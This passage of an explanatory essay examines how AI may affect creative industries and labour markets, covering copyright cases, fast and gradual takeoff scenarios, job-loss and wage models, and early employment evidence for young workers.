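In the United States, the dispute over training is mostly about fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other factors, whether the new use harms the market for the original. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case that authors brought over the training of Meta's language models, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that such cases could be decided by "market dilution", meaning that AI could harm authors by rapidly producing large numbers of competing works, even if none of them copied a particular book. He noted that the case lacked evidence of this. Later plaintiffs could use the findings by Chakrabarty and colleagues as such evidence, though defendants could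 answer that readers gained and that established authors are publishing more.

AI could still spread through creative work even if courts ruled that AI companies need licences. Universal and Warner, two of the largest record companies, sued the AI music company Suno over its use of their music, and Warner later settled and signed a licensing deal. Licences can bring new income to record companies and some musicians, but they also give AI music a secure legal basis. They do little to help freelance illustrators whose clients no longer need new pictures.

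Ownership of the output may be a more lasting obstacle. According to Reimers and Waldfogel, the US Copyright Office holds that copyright protects AI output only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements, and that writing prompts is not enough. A studio that generated an entire film from prompts might be unable to stop others from copying it. This gives studios a reason to keep people involved in creating valuable films and characters, but it won't deter someone who uploads thousands of songs to collect a few cents from each.

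Legal requirements can also help human artists keep part of a market. In Goldberg and Lam's study, human artists fared better in categories showing people, where sellers need permission to use someone's likeness.

### Lower pay or more creators

Pessimists expect AI to take over most ordinary creative work and push down pay for the rest. A study for CISAC, a federation of organisations that collect royalties for creators, estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. CISAC's members have an interest in stronger protection, so the figure may be too high. But studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goldberg and Lam both found that human artists produced less after AI arrived, even when the image generators were still crude.

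Lower costs are less likely to create extra work in entertainment than in software, because people can't listen to ten times as much music. They might still spend more on music, for example on concerts or songs for a particular occasion.

Optimists think AI lets people create things they previously lacked the skill or money to make. In a model described by the University of Florida (2026), the effect depends on how good the tools are. While AI tools are mediocre, beginners flood platforms with weak material, and good work becomes harder to find. As the tools improve, audiences get better material, and professionals can use AI to improve work that was already good.

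So far, researchers have found more evidence of falling demand for routine commissions than of large benefits for audiences. But they mostly count familiar products such as books, images and songs, so they could easily miss new kinds. A story that changes for every reader, or a game that someone generates for one evening with friends, might never appear in sales data.

### Whether people will keep paying for human work

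Many people say they prefer human work, but they don't object to every use of AI. In a 2026 survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 54% thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, but 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering one. Most respondents (80%) wanted clear labels on all AI music, including songs that people made with AI's help, and 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music.

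People can only act on such a preference if they know what they are buying. In an earlier Deezer survey, 97% of people could not tell AI songs from human ones in a blind test. None of the novels studied by Chakrabarty and colleagues disclosed whether they contained AI text. Amazon asks authors to declare AI-generated content but doesn't show readers these declarations.

Some businesses are trying to help customers distinguish human work from AI-generated work. Bandcamp, an online music store, has banned AI-generated music, and Deezer plans to let users exclude it from searches. One illustrator in the survey by Jiang and colleagues gained customers who wanted handmade work, and another now records how they make most pieces to prove that no AI was involved. If detection software stops working as AI improves, buyers may rely more on live performances, personal commissions and artists they already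 trust. That would favour established artists over beginners, who would find it harder to prove that their work is their own.

### Creative work in a gradual and a fast takeoff

No study has tested how creative work would change in a fast or gradual takeoff, so the comparison below is inference. It uses the same two scenarios as the earlier comparison of software, office work, medicine and manufacturing.

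In a gradual takeoff, AI would probably transform one medium after another. Routine writing and stock images have already changed a great deal. Music could follow as listeners and streaming services accept more AI tracks, and long films and complex games could change later. A writer who lost commissions might have time to learn video editing, and an illustrator could move into comics. Unions could renegotiate after seeing how studios had used the first synthetic performers. Courts would have time to hear evidence about real markets, and audiences could learn which labels to trust.

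In a fast takeoff, AI could improve at text, sound, video and interactive work at about the same time, which would leave creative workers few other media to move into. One person might describe a story in the morning and have a novel, a film and a game based on it by the evening. An agreement from 2026 might still be in force after the technology it covered had changed radically, and a copyright case could take longer than the takeoff.

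Fast progress in work that is easy to check would not guarantee good novels. AI might produce flawless animation long before it could write a story people want to finish. Companies could train it on what audiences watch, skip and buy, but this might teach it to hold people's attention rather than make anything they value afterwards.

Audiences would have limited time whether takeoff was fast or gradual. Even if AI did all paid work, someone who had worked eight hours a day and had five hours free would then have 13 free hours, or 2.6 times as many. The supply of films and songs could grow a thousandfold in the same period. Most new works would therefore have almost no audience, however good they were, and whoever controlled the recommendations would strongly influence what people saw.

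Demand for human work would probably survive too, but it may support fewer people than creative work does now. It would be strongest where customers are paying partly for the person, as with a concert or a portrait by a friend. Buyers of background music, product descriptions and stock images often don't know or care who made them, so demand for human work would be weakest there.

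## What happens when many sectors change at once

A fast takeoff could leave creative workers with few other media to move into, and workers in the rest of the economy with few other occupations. When AI disrupts one occupation at a time, workers in that occupation can look for jobs that AI hasn't changed yet, colleges know what to teach them, and lawmakers can deal with one problem before the next arrives. All of this becomes harder if AI disrupts many occupations within a few years, even if it eliminates no more jobs in total.

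### The same job losses over 20 years and over two

American employers hired 5.37 million people in October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (2026). EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026) puts the hiring rate at 3.4% of employment. Together, these figures imply about 158 million jobs. If AI eliminated 20% of them, about 32 million jobs would be lost.

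| | Over 20 years | Over 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost each month | 132,000 | 1.32 million |
| Compared with current monthly hires | 2.5% | 25% |
| Compared with current monthly layoffs | 8% | 82% |
| Unemployment if each displaced worker needs six months to find a job | 4.6% | 8.7% |

The last row starts from the present unemployment rate of about 4.1%, or 7 million people. Its figure for the two-year case is probably too low, because people take longer to find work when more of them are looking. If they needed a year, unemployment would pass 13%.

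The number of hires also makes the problem look easier than it is, because most hires replace somebody who has left. Total employment has grown by only 86,000 jobs a month this year, so even the slow loss would require employers to create far more new jobs than they do now.

Employers could avoid most layoffs by not replacing people who leave. Americans quit 3.3 million jobs a month, so leaving two in five of those jobs empty would eliminate 1.32 million jobs a month. Hiring would then fall by a quarter, which would hurt people looking for work, such as new graduates. Over 20 years, employers could make many of these cuts more gently by not replacing workers who retire. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, half of all workers retire within 20 years, but only 5% retire within two.

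Retraining also works less well when AI takes over occupations quickly. Suppose that each year AI takes over 3% of the occupations someone might train for. A two-year course then has about a 6% chance of preparing students for an occupation that AI has taken over by the time they graduate. If AI takes over 30% a year, the chance is 51%, and graduates who do find work may lose it before they have earned back the cost of the course.

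*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a related delay. AI lets firms produce the same output with fewer hours of paid work, but firms need time to expand their existing products, and entrepreneurs need time to develop new ones. In the model, a sudden gain in efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%. If the same gain is spread over seven years, the largest fall is about 0.25%, and hours recover after about seven years. If firms could expand instantly, total hours wouldn't fall at all.

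### What earlier shocks cost

In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), the economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter followed American men who had lost established jobs in mass layoffs. Those laid off when unemployment was below 6% went on to lose the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, compared with 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8%.

The two cases in the table fall on either side of that gap. If these figures applied to all 32 million workers, they would lose about 44 million years of earnings in the slow case and about 88 million in the fast one. These totals are rough, because many of the workers would be younger or less established than the men in the study. Unemployment in the study was also high because of recessions, whereas AI might eliminate jobs while the economy was growing. Even then, a displaced accountant would still compete with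 many other people for each opening.

The surge in Chinese exports to the United States in the 1990s and 2000s is a warning about how slowly people move to new places or jobs. In *The China Shock* (2016), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared parts of the country that made the same goods as China with parts that did not. In the places facing the most competition, wages and labour force participation stayed low and unemployment stayed high for at least a decade. Many people neither moved away nor found comparable work nearby, although there were plenty of jobs in the rest of the economy for much of that time.

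In a related study, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2016) attributed 2.0 to 2.4 million lost American jobs to Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011. Even the higher figure is only about 17,000 jobs a month, an eighth of the monthly loss in the 20-year example. The losses did so much damage partly because they fell on towns that depended on a few factories. Office work is more concentrated in large cities with many kinds of employer, which should help if AI changes one occupation at a time, but much less if it changes most office jobs together.

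### A race between automation and investment

Wages can also fall for people who keep their jobs. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model wages as depending on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of capital (machines, computers, buildings and other equipment). They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can.

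Their model has weak links too. People can do every task, and machines can do a growing share of them, but only if enough machines have been built. Automation tends to raise wages by making the economy more productive, but it also tends to lower them by moving workers into a shrinking set of human tasks. Investment in more machines raises wages by making the remaining human work more valuable.

Let K be the amount of capital, L the amount of labour, and Φ (phi) the share of tasks that machines can do. Labour stays scarce, and wages stay above what a comparable unit of capital earns, as long as:

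K ÷ L > Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

Korinek and Suh's simulations start with a capital-to-labour ratio of 4.6 and machines able to do 61% of tasks. If nobody added capital, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82%. Keeping labour scarce at 90% would take about twice the starting capital per worker, and at 99% it would take more than 21 times as much. Without enough capital, some people have to do tasks that machines could also do, so their wages can't exceed the cost of using a machine. In the simulations, wages would then be about 64% below their starting level.

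In the model, the speed of automation also affects wages before they collapse. If machines went from being able to do 61% of tasks to 70%, with no new capital, output would rise by 19% and wages would fall by 17%. Bringing wages back to where they began would take about 20% more capital, or nine years of growth at 2% a year. The same automation would therefore leave wages unchanged if it were spread over nine years, but cut them by about 13% if it happened in two. Higher returns would encourage more investment, but new factories and data centres would still take time to build.

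Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Growth eventually reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
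| Bout of automation | Many tasks very quickly, with a long tail left to people | Grows as capital accumulates | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The bout of automation most closely resembles a takeoff that transforms computer work and then stalls at physical jobs. Labour eventually becomes scarce again, but workers wait nine years for a pay rise. This delay matters for the dispute over weak links, because even a permanent supply of human tasks would not protect wages in the meantime.

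Faster automation can also be better for workers, up to a point. In Korinek and Suh's model, long-run wages grow fastest when machines take over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year, several times the historical rate that Jones and Tonetti estimated. Above 9%, automation outpaces investment and wage growth slows, and above 18% wages eventually collapse. These thresholds depend on the model's illustrative parameters and assume that some tasks always remain for people.

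Wages also depend on what else AI changes. If AI speeds up research enough, even people who earn no more than machines become richer, because everything becomes more productive. Scarce land or minerals have the opposite effect. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25.

Their model leaves out much of the cost of moving between jobs. Everyone finds work at the going wage, and in the main version workers can switch tasks instantly. The losses that Davis and von Wachter measured would therefore come on top of any fall in wages. The model also tracks wages rather than total income. A family that owned enough shares in AI companies could become richer as its wages fell.

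### Whether growth could pay for the adjustment

Faster growth could make it much easier to support people who lose their jobs. Suppose a fifth of all workers lose their jobs and the government replaces 70% of their pay. If they earned average wages and pay makes up two-thirds of output, this would cost about 9% of the economy's original output. An economy growing by 2% a year would take about four and a half years to grow by that much, while one growing by 10% would take less than a year.

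Governments would still have to collect the money, and much of the growth might go to the owners of AI companies and data centres. A harder problem is that if weak links hold back output, AI could eliminate many office jobs years before the economy grows much. The government would then have to borrow or tax people whose incomes were not rising. A fast takeoff in capability is therefore easier to pay for if output also rises quickly.

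Cheaper goods could help too. Someone whose pay falls by 10% can still buy about 6% more if prices fall by 15%. But AI would first make things like software and legal documents cheaper, and most households spend little on those. If AI made everything in a tenth of a family's budget free, the family could buy only 11% more of everything else. Rent and home care might not get cheaper for years, and lower prices are little help to someone who has lost their whole income.

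New firms may be the best reason for optimism. Between 1982 and 1998, as businesses adopted computers, new American firms created an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net of about a million, according to Esposito and Zhang. They also cite an estimate that about 60% of employed Americans in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Recent studies have found that people are starting 10% to 20% more businesses in industries where AI can help founders.

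Those businesses might hire fewer people than earlier start-ups, since AI could do the work of their first employees. The new jobs of the computer age also took decades to accumulate. Esposito and Zhang work for micro1, which recruits people to help train AI, so they have some stake in the idea that AI creates work.

AI could speed up the adjustment by tutoring people who are changing careers, matching them with employers and processing benefit claims. This would help most with delays caused by paperwork or a shortage of teachers. It would help less if there were too few suitable jobs, or if AI took over the new occupation soon after people had learned it.

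### When laws and defences have to change together

The institutions that would help people adapt would also fall behind. In a fast takeoff, legislators might face mass unemployment, an electricity shortage and an AI-assisted crime wave in the same session. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so governments need to start building them before AI develops the capabilities they are meant to guard against. They recommend preparing emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress, including one that badly disrupts the labour market.

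Some defences could keep pace. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both work mostly with software, so AI could find a weakness and write a repair at about the same speed. But people still run the organisations that have to install the repair. A hospital might wait weeks to install an update because it has to check that its equipment will keep working, while an attacker has no such reason to wait.

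Biology may favour the attacker more. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself. If infections doubled every week, they would multiply about a thousandfold in ten weeks. Even if AI had designed a vaccine and factories had the doses ready on the first day, giving it to 300 million people at three million a day would take 100 days. Chan and colleagues add that society would be in more danger if AI could help with biological weapons before developers had adequate safeguards against misuse.

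A narrow takeoff would be easier to manage. If AI became superhuman at mathematics or software long before it was superhuman at everything, governments would have more time to prepare. AI might also help officials draft and test policies or help opposing groups find common ground. Policy decisions would still need public consent, which is hard to speed up.

### What the labour market shows so far

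So far, the American labour market looks nothing like the two-year example. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September 2026, and job openings in October were the highest in more than two years. NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026) reports that layoffs were the lowest in more than two years. But the layoff rate in the information sector, which includes software publishers and media companies, rose to 2.7%, the highest on record apart from the start of the pandemic.

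Economists describe the present job market as "low-fire, low-hire", so young people are a good group to check for early effects of AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and found no widespread job losses from AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

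Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% in July 2025. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

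Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, grouped workers aged 22 to 24 by state and industry. In the fifth of these groups with the most exposure to AI, employment fell by 12% over the ten quarters after OpenAI released ChatGPT, again mainly because employers hired fewer of these workers.

AI may not be the main cause of the fall in junior hiring. Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release. He suspects remote work, and a New York Fed analysis found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs people can do remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after accounting for remote work and interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education and is larger in their payroll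 sample than in national surveys. They present their findings as early descriptive evidence and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

Unemployment among recent college graduates did not spike in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, according to *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). Nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. New graduates enter the market from June to August, so this was a good time to look for signs that AI was making it much harder for them to find any job. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but that broader rate did not rise significantly either. Fairlie and Wu found some link between unemployment in 2026 and occupations that allow remote work, which fits Deming's explanation.

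These findings don't necessarily conflict. A graduate who can't get a job in software but becomes a care worker counts as a loss in the exposed occupations but not as unemployed. One who goes back to university drops out of Fairlie and Wu's sample. The 10% rise in less exposed jobs suggests that many young people can still find other work, though a job outside their field may pay less or make poor use of their degree. In a fast takeoff, those other jobs could decline as quickly as the ones people were leaving.
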